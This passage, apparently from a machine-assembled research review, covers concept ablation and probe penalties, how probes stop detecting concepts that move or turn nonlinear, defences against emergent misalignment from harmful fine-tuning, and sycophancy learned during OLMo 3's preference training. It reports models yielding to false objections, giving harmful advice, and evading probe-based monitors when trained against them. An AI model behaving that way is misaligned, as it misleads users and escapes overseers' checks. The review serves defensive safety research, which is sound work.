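To find the background direction, they pasted 64 birds onto both backgrounds and took the difference of means. They then penalised the model's use of that direction. If $s(z)$ is the model's score for an answer, the simplest penalty is

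$$\lambda\,\big(\nabla s(z) \cdot v\big)^2$$

which measures how fast the score changes as the activation moves along $v$. A variant called Gradient × Input multiplies this rate by the activation's own value along $v$ before squaring. Another, Shuffle, replaces that value with the one from another image and penalises any change in the score. Applied at the last layer, with all the weights trainable, the penalties raised worst-group accuracy to between 93 and 97.7 per cent.

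Fel and colleagues tested these penalties alongside three ablation methods (projection, INLP and LEACE). With both approaches, the direction that originally detected the background sometimes stopped doing so. This could happen because the model now represented the background along a new direction, represented it nonlinearly, or no longer represented it at all.

### A new direction

When the penalty stayed on the original direction, the model came to represent the background along a different one. Fel and colleagues explain this with a small linear network in which a projection $P$ removes an unwanted input $x_u$. Let $w$ be the weights that turn the projected activation into an output, and $\delta$ the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. The encoder's weights for the unwanted input, $W_u$, then change at the rate

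$$\dot{W}_u = -(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\, x_u]$$

The average on the right is nonzero as long as the model's errors are correlated with the missing input. So if the input helps with the task, training starts to rebuild it immediately. The new version grows along $Pw$, the direction already used to calculate the output, while the old version doesn't change and is still removed by the projection.

Recomputing the direction lets the defender follow this movement. On Waterbirds with Gradient × Input, recomputing it every 50 training steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85 to 95 per cent. When the interval was 5,000 steps, the model's use of the background increased again between updates. The right interval depends on how fast the concept returns, which depends on the learning rate and how much using the concept would lower the loss.

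Frequent recomputation can cause a different problem. Fel and colleagues trained a small network with one unwanted input, whose accuracy could reach 80.6 per cent with that input and 65.2 per cent without it. They repeatedly recomputed the direction and projected it out:

| Interval between recomputations | Can a linear probe read the input before the next one? | Accuracy just after a new projection |
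|---|---|---|
| 20 steps or more | Yes ($R^2$ of 0.90 to 0.93) | About 50% |
| 10 steps or fewer | No ($R^2$ of at most 0.014) | 80% |

$R^2$ is the share of the input's variation that the probe explains. At the longer intervals, the rebuilt input shared a direction with inputs the model needed, so each new projection damaged those inputs too. At the shorter intervals, the model still used the unwanted input almost fully. Linear probes could no longer find it, but a nonlinear probe explained 99 per cent of its variation.

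Each result in the table comes from a single run. In five other runs, recomputing every 20 steps was already frequent enough to produce the hidden form, so a defender cannot take a safe interval from this experiment.

### Erasure

Sometimes the model stopped representing the background. This happened under Gradient × Input, which multiplies the score's sensitivity to the background by the activation's value along the background direction. If the sensitivity is 2 and the value is 0.5, the penalty is $(2 \times 0.5)^2 = 1$. Training can bring the penalty to zero by reducing the sensitivity, which makes the model ignore the background, or by reducing the value, which removes the background from the activation.

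At the last layer, a newly trained nonlinear probe then failed too, like the original one. This removal was the most complete in the Waterbirds experiment, which may suit a defender who wants the concept gone. But it leaves a monitor nothing to detect and harms any part of the task that needs the concept. Fel and colleagues could prevent this erasure by blocking the gradient through the activation's value, so that training could lower the penalty only by reducing the sensitivity.

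### A nonlinear code

LEACE produced the most misleading result. Fel and colleagues applied it at layer 9 while still training all the model's weights, then measured how well different probes could detect the background. They used AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it, where 0.5 is chance. The original direction scored 0.44 and a newly trained linear probe scored 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within two layers of layer 9, linear probes could detect the background again.

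LEACE had made the two groups' averages equal, but their activations still varied in different directions, which can carry information about the group. For example, suppose images with water have activations of $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$, and images with land have $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$. Both groups average $(0, 0)$, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but the product of the two numbers is always $1$ for water and $-1$ for land.

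A later layer can easily recover the difference. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two ReLU units can calculate the absolute value of a sum, because $|a + b| = \text{ReLU}(a + b) + \text{ReLU}(-a - b)$. In the example, this value is 2 for water and 0 for land, so a linear probe can distinguish them.

The linear probes' scores of 0.44 and 0.59 are consistent with the guarantee, even though neither is exactly 0.5. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can have the same average for images with and without the concept and still be informative under AUROC, which measures ranking, not loss. For example, suppose every image with the concept scores 1, while 90 per cent of those without it score 0 and the rest score 10. Both groups average 1, but a random image with the concept outranks a random one without it 90 per cent of the time.

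The model can use a nonlinear code only if a later layer can decode it. When Fel and colleagues removed the nonlinear layer after the projection in their small network, the code still formed, but accuracy fell to 50 per cent. A language model has nonlinear layers after almost any point where a defender might intervene.

Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. This would also remove a concept that became linearly readable again in a later layer. But they developed it for models with fixed weights, so their results do not show whether it would still remove the concept while the weights are being trained.

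### Why a good detector can be a poor direction to ablate

A probe's direction is chosen to detect a concept, and projecting it out may leave much of the concept behind. Suppose an activation is $(c + n, n)$, where $c$ is 1 when the concept is present and $-1$ when it is absent, and $n$ is unrelated noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise and gives $c$ exactly, so its direction is proportional to $(1, -1)$.

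Projecting out the probe's direction turns the activation into $(n + c/2,\ n + c/2)$. The original probe now outputs zero, but the concept still shifts both numbers, and a new linear probe can detect it. The difference of means is proportional to $(1, 0)$, the direction in which the concept moves the activation. Projecting that out leaves $(0, n)$, which does not depend on the concept.

In general, the best linear probe points along $\Sigma^{-1}v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations and $v$ is the direction in which the concept moves them. This direction matches $v$ when the activations vary equally in every direction. On Waterbirds, with the image model frozen, penalising the difference of means gave about 90 per cent worst-group accuracy, compared with about 80 per cent for a probe direction estimated from the same data.

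Sparse autoencoders contain both kinds of direction. The encoder detects a feature and the decoder writes the feature back into the activation, so Fel and colleagues recommend monitoring with the encoder's direction and intervening with the decoder's.

### Encoding a concept and relying on it

A model can encode a concept without relying on it. For example, a model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender and still give the same score when only the gender changes. Safety training often needs to change how a model uses a concept without removing the concept itself. A model has to recognise that a request is harmful in order to refuse it, so ablating "harmful" from its activations could weaken the refusals the defender wants to keep.

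Penalising a model for using a concept can leave the concept encoded in its activations. At layer 9 on Waterbirds, such penalties gave worst-group accuracies of 85.9 to 93.8 per cent, better than projection, INLP or LEACE, and the original direction still detected the background with an AUROC of at least 0.98. At the last layer, the background remained readable under some penalties, but not under the most accurate ones.

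A tester therefore cannot tell from a failed probe whether the concept has gone, moved or changed form. Fel and colleagues propose five levels of monitoring, each allowing more of the original probe to change than the last. The results for LEACE at layer 9 show why testers need more than one level.

| Level | What the tester uses | Background after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original direction | 0.44 |
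| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | 0.59 |
| 3 | A nonlinear probe at the same layer | Above 0.98 |
| 4 | A probe at another layer | Linearly readable again within two layers |
| 5 | A separate model that examines the input or output | Does not test what the first model encodes |

If level 1 fails and level 2 succeeds, the concept has probably moved to a new direction. Success only at level 3 suggests a nonlinear code. Failure at the first three levels is evidence that the concept was erased at that layer, though the probes could still miss a more complicated code. None of these levels shows whether the model relies on the concept, so the tester also has to change the concept and see if the model's answers change.

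### How far the results carry over to language models

Waterbirds is a vision task with a simple shortcut, and the finding that frequent recomputation can drive a concept into a nonlinear code comes from toy networks. The explanation for why a concept reappears in a new direction is more general. Fel and colleagues extend it to residual networks, the design that language models use. Each layer in these networks adds its output to a shared running activation, so every layer below the ablation receives a signal to rebuild the concept. Attention, which moves information between tokens, could also bring the concept back from another position in the text.

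*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that language models can rebuild a concept after it is ablated. It deliberately trains them to do so, with the aim of making refusal survive the loss of any one direction. In four standard chat models, ablating a single refusal direction made attacks succeed much more often. The training method finds a refusal direction, ablates it at every layer on harmful prompts, and trains the model to refuse anyway. It then finds another direction, ablates both, and trains the model again, continuing for ten rounds. A KL penalty on harmless prompts keeps the model from refusing everything.

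After this training, ablating all ten directions in Llama-3-8B raised the share of harmful prompts that succeeded from 0 to only 1 per cent. Ablating all ten raised the share to 97 per cent in a comparison model, for which each training round had ablated only the latest direction and left the earlier ones available. The comparison model had also learned several directions that could cause refusals, but they did not work independently.

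The last five of the main model's ten directions were barely active on harmful prompts, but the model kept refusing when Coalson and Hong ablated all ten. They suggest, but did not test, that later rounds may have built refusals through nonlinear operations. That would match the Waterbirds result.

The training data rewarded refusals in every round, so the pressure to rebuild them was strong. A fine-tuning attack may create similar pressure to rebuild the behaviour its examples directly teach. The pressure towards emergent misalignment is probably weaker, because a dataset of bad financial advice, for example, does not reward hostile answers to unrelated questions.

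In other language-model experiments, a concept changed direction but stayed linearly readable. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to lower a probe's harmfulness score, backpropagating through the probe into the model's activations. Within 50 updates, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, but a new linear probe still scored 0.84 to 0.86. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe scored 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones, while new linear probes still worked. Nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the new linear ones, so there was little sign of a nonlinear code. Sycophancy also stayed linearly readable in a separate experiment.

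The original harmfulness probe remained much more effective, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86, when its score served only as a reward for the model's text and no gradient passed through the activations. A provider that wants to use the same probe for training and monitoring therefore has good reason to avoid backpropagating through it. These results come from single runs that trained against a probe instead of ablating a direction.

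Nadaf tested ablation as a defence against emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before fine-tuning, he ran the model on identical answers under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one. He used the differences in its activations to find a small set of "persona" directions, then projected out these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent of answers to zero, while projecting out the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent.

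The narrow behaviour in the training data disappeared too, with its score falling from 0.902 to 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nadaf points out that giving reckless advice on one subject may be part of the same persona, and that he measured the narrow and broad behaviours on the same alignment scale. A provider defending against an attack would welcome the removal of both, but the experiment does not show that ablation can separate a harmful trait from related behaviour that a customer wants.

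Ablation worked much less well after the model had become misaligned. Projecting the persona directions out of its activations as it wrote answers removed only 36 per cent of the misalignment. In another test, Nadaf tried to remove the directions from the weights, but it took no more steering to bring back misaligned answers in the edited model than in the unedited one. About 97 per cent of the persona signal had re-formed within the directions he had cleared.

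An intervention that works at first can also stop working with longer training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu added a penalty whenever fine-tuning moved any of their 20 features further in the misaligned direction than it was in the original model. Across six kinds of bad data, one pass of training with this penalty produced 93 per cent less emergent misalignment than training without it, while the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points. But when they continued training on the same data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties.

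They traced the return of misalignment to layer 20, where they had applied the penalty, or the layers before it. Freezing all the later layers did not prevent the return. The misalignment disappeared when they replaced the retrained model's layer-20 activations with the original model's as it generated each token. When they repeated their search, they found new features at that layer that could also steer the model towards misaligned answers. Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower during another long run. As on Waterbirds, training moved the concept, so the defender had to update the target.

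## How do the defences compare on the same bad data?

The results so far come from different models, datasets and tests, so they are a poor basis for choosing between defences. Kaczér and colleagues tested several defences on the same data. Their selected safety examples stopped broad misalignment but left the narrow bad behaviour in place. Most of the other defences also prevented broad misalignment, but the defences differed much more in how well they stopped the model from learning the behaviour in the bad examples.

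### The experiment

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on four datasets: insecure code and subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run used LoRA and made one pass through 5,400 examples.

The comparison included a KL penalty on the customer's own data, with $\lambda = 0.1$; LDIFS, which penalises changes in the activations; preventive steering, which supplies an unwanted trait from outside during training; and two main kinds of mixing. Plain mixing added ordinary harmless conversations equal to 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data. Selected mixing added the same amount, but chose the examples by their loss gap and left out refusals.

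The remaining method, inoculation prompting, changes the training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it after training. In their simplest example, every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts include "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English once the instruction is removed. The instruction already makes the model more likely to answer in Spanish, so training changes the weights less to produce Spanish. In a blog post on the method, Anthropic notes that preventive steering can be seen as a variant of it.

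The instruction has to suit the trait. Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of "overinoculation", in which the instruction drew out more of a trait than the training answers contained and training then reduced it. In its post, Anthropic adds that how strongly an instruction elicits a behaviour only roughly predicts how well it will protect the model, and that longer training sometimes weakened the protection.

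To measure broad misalignment, Kaczér and colleagues asked each model 24 open-ended questions unrelated to its training data. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. One that scored 20 for alignment and 40 for coherence counted as incoherent. The researchers also reported incoherence, because a defence could lower the misalignment rate just by making the model write nonsense.

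### Misalignment on general questions

The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from the 7-billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 0.08 per cent.

| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 25.29 | 19.75 | 26.25 |
| LDIFS | 3.64 | 26.75 | 20.21 | 24.42 |
| KL penalty | 0.38 | 2.96 | 1.58 | 2.04 |
| Preventive steering | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.75 |
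| Plain mixing | 0.58 | 2.33 | 4.42 | 1.38 |
| Selected mixing | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.48 | 1.26 |

LDIFS barely reduced misalignment, and changing its strength a hundredfold made little difference. Preventive steering and selected mixing each removed more than 92 per cent of the misalignment on every dataset. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small gaps between the best methods are weak evidence about which is better.

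The results of preventive steering depended heavily on its strength, the multiple of the trait direction that the program adds. At a strength of 1, 0.72 per cent of the answers from the model trained on insecure code were misaligned, but 55 per cent were incoherent, compared with 19 per cent without a defence. At a strength of 5, which the table uses, 3.4 per cent were incoherent.

With plain mixing, adding more safety data made answers less coherent. With legal advice, raising the share of safety data from 5 to 20 per cent cut misalignment from 2.33 to 0.71 per cent but raised incoherence from 20 to 33 per cent. At the same 20 per cent share, selected mixing produced about 13 per cent incoherence.

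### Misalignment on the subject of the bad data

Kaczér and colleagues also asked each model 30 held-out questions from the dataset it had trained on. The percentages of bad answers look very different:

| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.96 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 1.90 |
| None | 51.60 | 22.73 | 51.73 | 16.83 |
| LDIFS | 52.98 | 22.03 | 51.27 | 17.70 |
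| KL penalty | 25.69 | 9.20 | 35.77 | 6.57 |
| Preventive steering | 51.28 | 3.93 | 29.67 | 6.17 |
| Plain mixing | 51.69 | 21.20 | 52.00 | 17.23 |
| Selected mixing | 52.80 | 21.73 | 52.35 | 18.23 |

Kaczér and colleagues consider a high number here good, because customers may want the narrow behaviour. By that standard, selected mixing is the best method in the experiment.

A provider facing a deliberate attack should often prefer a low rate of bad answers in the domain the attacker targeted. If the attacker wanted a model that gives dangerous medical advice, selected mixing did not stop the attack, only its side effects. The model still gave bad answers to about half of the medical questions, which are what people would ask a model sold for medical use.

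The KL penalty can satisfy either goal, depending on its strength. On medical data, $\lambda = 0.03$ left the taught behaviour intact and halved broad misalignment, to 10.25 per cent. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, and bad medical answers fell to 6.60 per cent. At $\lambda = 1$, they fell to 0.79 per cent, close to the model's original rate. The penalty can therefore remove more than it did in the single result at $\lambda = 0.1$, but a stronger penalty also harms honest customers more.

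Preventive steering greatly reduced the bad legal advice but had almost no effect on insecure code. Perhaps the direction it added had little to do with writing insecure code, so training still changed the weights to produce that behaviour.

### The larger model

The results for the 32-billion-parameter model, averaged here over the four datasets, include inoculation prompting:

| Defence | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned on the taught subject |
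|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 44.4% |
| KL penalty | 2.8% | 18.7% |
| Preventive steering | 0.6% | 13.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 4.5% | 31.7% |
| Plain mixing | 5.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected mixing | 4.5% | 40.7% |

Preventive steering did best by a wide margin for a defender who wants to remove both kinds of misalignment. Its average on the taught subject combines very different misalignment rates, 46.3 per cent for insecure code and no more than 3.2 per cent for each kind of bad advice.

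Inoculation prompting removed some of the taught behaviour, but less than the KL penalty did. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also found that inoculation prompting reduces misalignment both within the taught subject and outside it. On questions outside the subject, it did about as well as a method that prepares the model in an earlier stage of training, and it left less misalignment than that method on questions within the subject.

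Choosing safety examples by their loss gap helped less on this model. Selected mixing beat plain mixing on code and medical advice but did slightly worse on legal and security advice. The amount of safety data mattered more than how it was selected. When selected examples were increased tenfold, to 50 per cent of the fine-tuning data, broad misalignment fell below 0.5 per cent on all four datasets. The model still gave bad answers to 60.3 per cent of the medical questions, compared with 64.3 per cent without a defence, so the extra safety data did not remove the bad medical advice it had learned.

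Kaczér and colleagues also tried safety examples with answers written by the original model. When these made up 20 per cent of the fine-tuning data, incoherence on general questions fell to below 1 per cent on every dataset, compared with about 7 per cent for plain mixing. Broad misalignment was also slightly lower. Unlike the loss-gap score, this method does not require a provider to train any misaligned models first.

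### What honest customers lose

A provider that cannot tell attackers from other customers has to apply a defence to everyone. Kaczér and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on harmless tasks.

OpSwap, a set of arithmetic problems, tests whether a model can still learn something that contradicts what it already knows. The easiest tier uses ordinary arithmetic, and the other three change what the symbols mean. If plus and times trade places, for example, 4 + 2 equals 8. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model solved at most 1 per cent of the problems in each of those three tiers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to between 30 and 38 per cent, and adding plain mixing or LDIFS made little difference. With the KL penalty, the model scored 0, 1 and 0 per cent, the same as before training.

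The formula for a single prediction does not explain why learning was blocked so completely. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it gives a taught token a final probability above 0.9, even if the original model almost never wrote that token. A solution that needed ten such tokens would still be correct about 39 per cent of the time. Kaczér and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their training may have stopped far short of the final probabilities the formula predicts, but ordinary fine-tuning learned the task in a run of the same length. Alternatively, their code may have given the penalty more weight than 0.1 suggests, for example by summing it over tokens while averaging the cross-entropy loss.

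The KL penalty did not reduce accuracy on a more realistic task, answering questions about passages in Faroese. The original model got no answers exactly right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to 41.6 per cent, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 44.6 per cent. The answers are phrases from the passage, so the original model may already have given the right words a fair probability, whereas OpSwap requires answers to which it would have given a low probability. These two tasks therefore make it hard to predict how often a KL penalty would reduce accuracy on customers' own tasks.

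Preventive steering raised average accuracy over five runs on Faroese from 40.7 per cent with no defence to 48.9 per cent at a strength of 5. Kaczér and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that steering may have reduced overfitting.

The same method badly disrupted reinforcement learning. In this experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote four answers to each school mathematics problem, and training reinforced those that scored better than the others. The table shows average accuracy on 100 new problems over three runs.

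| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no defence | 90.7% |
| With preventive steering, strength 1 | 66.0% |
| With preventive steering, strength 5 | 38.3% |
| With inoculation prompting | 91.0% |
| With KL penalty, 0.1 | 87.7% |
| With KL penalty, 1.0 | 61.3% |
| With plain mixing, 5% | 91.3% |

At full strength, steering left the model much worse than before training. A likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model learns from answers it writes itself, so adding an "evil" direction to its activations can spoil those answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the training answers are fixed. Results with steering varied widely between runs (standard deviation of about 10 percentage points).

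### Side effects on refusals

Preventive steering can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests, even when the trait it targets is unrelated to refusal. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that taught either flattery or making things up. They added the matching trait direction during training at strengths from 0 to 3.

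When the data taught the models to make things up, steering cut the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench test that succeeded from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B and from 61.0 to 22.0 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. But it barely reduced Llama's tendency to make things up. Expression of that trait was still 94.6 per cent at full steering strength. Training on this data had itself badly weakened refusals, so steering may mostly have counteracted that damage.

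With flattery, the effect on safety was small and depended on the test. On Llama, HarmBench successes rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent, while compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 per cent. On Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench successes did not change overall, but XSTest compliance rose from 42 to 59 per cent. General knowledge and coherence scores stayed steady, so a provider that checked only those would have missed the changes. Each result comes from a single run.

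Tang and colleagues' results also make preventive steering look less effective than it did in Kaczér and colleagues' experiment. Tang and colleagues used training data that taught the target trait directly, and the trait persisted. The two studies do not contradict each other, because Tang and colleagues used lower steering strengths and different data. But near-zero misalignment on general questions does not guarantee that steering will block what the training examples themselves teach.

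### Other comparisons

Other studies rank the methods differently. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke et al., 2025) compared seven methods on Qwen3-8B models fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. A KL penalty gave a better trade-off between preventing misalignment and learning the task than mixing in safety data did. Mixing in only about 300 safety examples failed to prevent broad misalignment, and weighting them heavily enough to prevent it made the model worse at its task.

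This disagrees with Kaczér and colleagues' success with mixing, but the methods differed somewhat. Azarbal and colleagues calculated the penalty on the safety examples instead of the customer's data. Their safety examples were also few and narrow, and a more varied set worked better. They counted any answer scoring below 80 for alignment as misaligned, whereas Kaczér and colleagues counted only those below 30, so mildly bad answers affected only Azarbal and colleagues' results.

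Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their penalty on 20 internal features with a KL penalty, preventive steering, inoculation prompting and steering after training. Across six kinds of bad data, their method removed more broad misalignment than the others while keeping the same amount of the taught behaviour. Like Kaczér and colleagues, they wanted the model to keep giving the bad advice it had learned. The model gave that advice almost as often as before even when the penalty removed most of the broad misalignment, so the result offers little to a defender who wants to stop the advice itself.

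Unlike these comparisons, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) included concept ablation, along with preventive steering, inoculation prompting and a KL penalty, in nine experiments on five model families. Its own method first trains a LoRA adapter to carry the unwanted trait. The provider freezes this adapter and keeps it attached while training a second one on the customer's data, then removes the first. Preventive steering works on the same principle.

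On average, inoculation adapters suppressed unwanted traits better than concept ablation or preventive steering did, but they kept less of what the training was supposed to teach. In *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, a summary of the work, the researchers caution that results depended strongly on the experiment. The uncertainty was too wide to say how much better their method was than preventive steering or inoculation prompting. They also designed three of the nine experiments to be hard for inoculation prompting.

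Stopping training early is a simpler option that Kaczér and colleagues did not test. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) recommends it as a baseline because it requires no changes to the data and no access to the model's activations, and reports tests on models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Early stopping can help only if the model learns the customer's task before it becomes misaligned, and in a deliberate attack the task may be the bad behaviour itself.

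Kaczér and colleagues did not compare filtering with the other defences either, and they used only Qwen models in these experiments. They also did not ask general questions that contained cues from the training data. Their held-out questions test, for example, whether a model still gives bad medical advice, but not whether a medical setting would also make it deceptive or hostile on other subjects. *Conditional misalignment* found that mixing and inoculation prompting can both leave misalignment that such cues trigger, so these methods' low scores on general questions may understate how misaligned the models still are.

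In earlier work on inoculation prompting, Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. The models behaved well by default, but telling them "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. A system prompt about writing code also brought some of it back, even when it asked for secure code.

*Inoculation Adapters* tests such cues in three experiments. Inoculation prompting left several strong triggers for the unwanted trait. The basic form of the paper's own method left no detectable triggers beyond those already in the original model or in a model trained only on safe data. Versions that kept more of the customer's intended behaviour left more triggers, though weaker ones than inoculation prompting did. Direct requests for the unwanted trait also often produced more of it than they did in the model trained only on safe data.

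## What works when no training example shows the unwanted behaviour?

The training data in those comparisons contained answers that were bad in themselves, even if a filter might have missed some of them. A model can also pick up an unwanted behaviour during ordinary development without any such answers. During preference training, the open language model OLMo 3 became much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, although its data contained almost no examples of a model doing this. Ai2, which developed OLMo 3, publishes the preferred and rejected answers from that training, so other researchers could search them for the cause.

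Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured the change with two-turn conversations. The model first answered a multiple-choice question. The user then objected, for example by saying the answer was wrong and the model should acknowledge the mistake. The researchers used 11 objections and 1,000 questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

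OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter model switched 12.5 per cent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 31.6 per cent after the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO). The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, raised the rate only to 33.0 per cent.

### Learning from the difference between two answers

DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$). Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, and $\pi_0$ the probability from a reference model, here a frozen copy from before DPO. The program computes a margin

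$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]$$

and minimises the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At the start the two models are identical, so $m$ is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then at $\beta = 1$ the margin rises to 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.22.

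The loss depends only on how the two answers differ. Doubling the probability of both leaves the margin unchanged. The model therefore learns whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, including differences nobody intended to reward.

DPO already includes a form of regularization. It comes from the problem of maximising a reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the solution as

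$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

So OLMo 3 became more sycophantic despite a pull towards its earlier self.

In about half of OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. This method, called delta learning, relies on the gap in quality between the two. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 picked a better and a worse answer from those written by a pool of 23 models.

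When the same two models write every pair, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(y) = \log\frac{p_{\text{large}}(y)}{p_{\text{small}}(y)}$$

In effect, DPO trains the student to distinguish the two models' responses, then to write more like the large model and less like the small one. In the test conversations, Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 13.6 per cent of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6 per cent, so this reward would favour giving in.

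Blank and colleagues retrained OLMo 3 in several ways to find out where the behaviour came from:

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on the full dataset | 31.6% |
| DPO on the delta-learning pairs | 38.1% |
| The same pairs with preferred and rejected swapped | 0.6% |
| DPO on the pairs GPT-4.1 picked | 21.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers | 21.3% |

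When trained on the delta-learning pairs, the student gave in almost three times as often as Qwen3-32B. Exaggerating how Qwen3-32B differs from Qwen3-0.6B could produce that result, but imitating Qwen3-32B would not. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. Six other training methods that contrast good and bad answers brought the rate to between 32.4 and 44.5 per cent.

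Across 15 pairs of models used to write the answers, the logarithm of the ratio between their sycophancy rates explained 76 per cent of the variation in the student's rate. OLMo 2 7B is more sycophantic than OLMo 2 32B, and the student's rate was higher when the smaller model wrote the preferred answers (17.9 per cent) than when the larger one did (11.9 per cent). Size alone therefore does not account for the student's sycophancy. In one exception to the overall pattern, two small Llama models had similar rates (26.3 and 24.2 per cent), yet training on their answers raised the student's rate to 21.9 per cent, so some other difference between the models must matter too.

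### Searching the data

Multi-turn conversations made up only 4 per cent of OLMo 3's preference data. Blank and colleagues found 11 in which the user corrected the model on a fact, and the model did not give in to a false objection in any of them.

They also had an LLM judge score how far each answer endorsed the user's view, whether that view was right or wrong. The judge found agreement in 5.93 per cent of preferred answers and 6.41 per cent of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6 per cent of the time. The content of the pairs should therefore have taught the model to correct its users.

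Fel and colleagues repeated the search with a judge that looked specifically for sycophancy. The judge flagged less than 1 per cent of the data, and again more of the flagged answers were rejected than preferred.

Probes did little better. Blank and colleagues measured how closely the difference between the two answers in each training pair matched the change DPO had made to the model's activations on the test questions. Removing the 60,000 closest matches did not reduce sycophancy. Fel and colleagues used a different direction to remove 30,000 pairs, which reduced sycophancy by a small but statistically significant amount. The words that most activated their probe looked much like those that activated a random direction.

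Training on random subsets of the data helps explain why removing pairs achieved so little. Training on 10,000 delta-learning pairs raised sycophancy only slightly, to 14.3 per cent. Sycophancy reached 27.3 per cent with 50,000 pairs and 31.1 per cent with 75,000, almost as high as with the full dataset. A filter that deleted tens of thousands of pairs would still leave enough to produce most of the effect.

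A difference spread this widely can be invisible in any one pair and still be clear on average. Suppose some feature of the answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is 0.02 higher in preferred answers. The preferred answer will have more of it in only 50.6 per cent of pairs. But over 125,000 pairs, the average difference is five times its standard error, so training can pick it up.

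Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that, in the preference data of OLMo 3 and two other open models, preferred answers lay on average slightly further along a sycophancy direction than rejected answers.

Filtering preference data can work when fewer examples carry the behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how OLMo 2 7B learned during DPO to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the pairs a probe flagged and retraining significantly reduced this compliance. Blank and colleagues, who used the same method in their own search, put the reduction at 63 per cent after removing 30,000 pairs.

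Supervised fine-tuning data can also be hard to filter. The post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that, for most behaviours, filtering OLMo's data with LLM judges, probes or gradient-based scores worked no better than removing documents at random. For example, removing the 10 per cent of documents that the methods ranked highest did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often, even though fewer than 0.2 per cent of the documents contained both the word "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern". The same methods could find bad examples that the researchers had mixed into harmless data, and the LLM judge did this best.

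### Comparing the remedies

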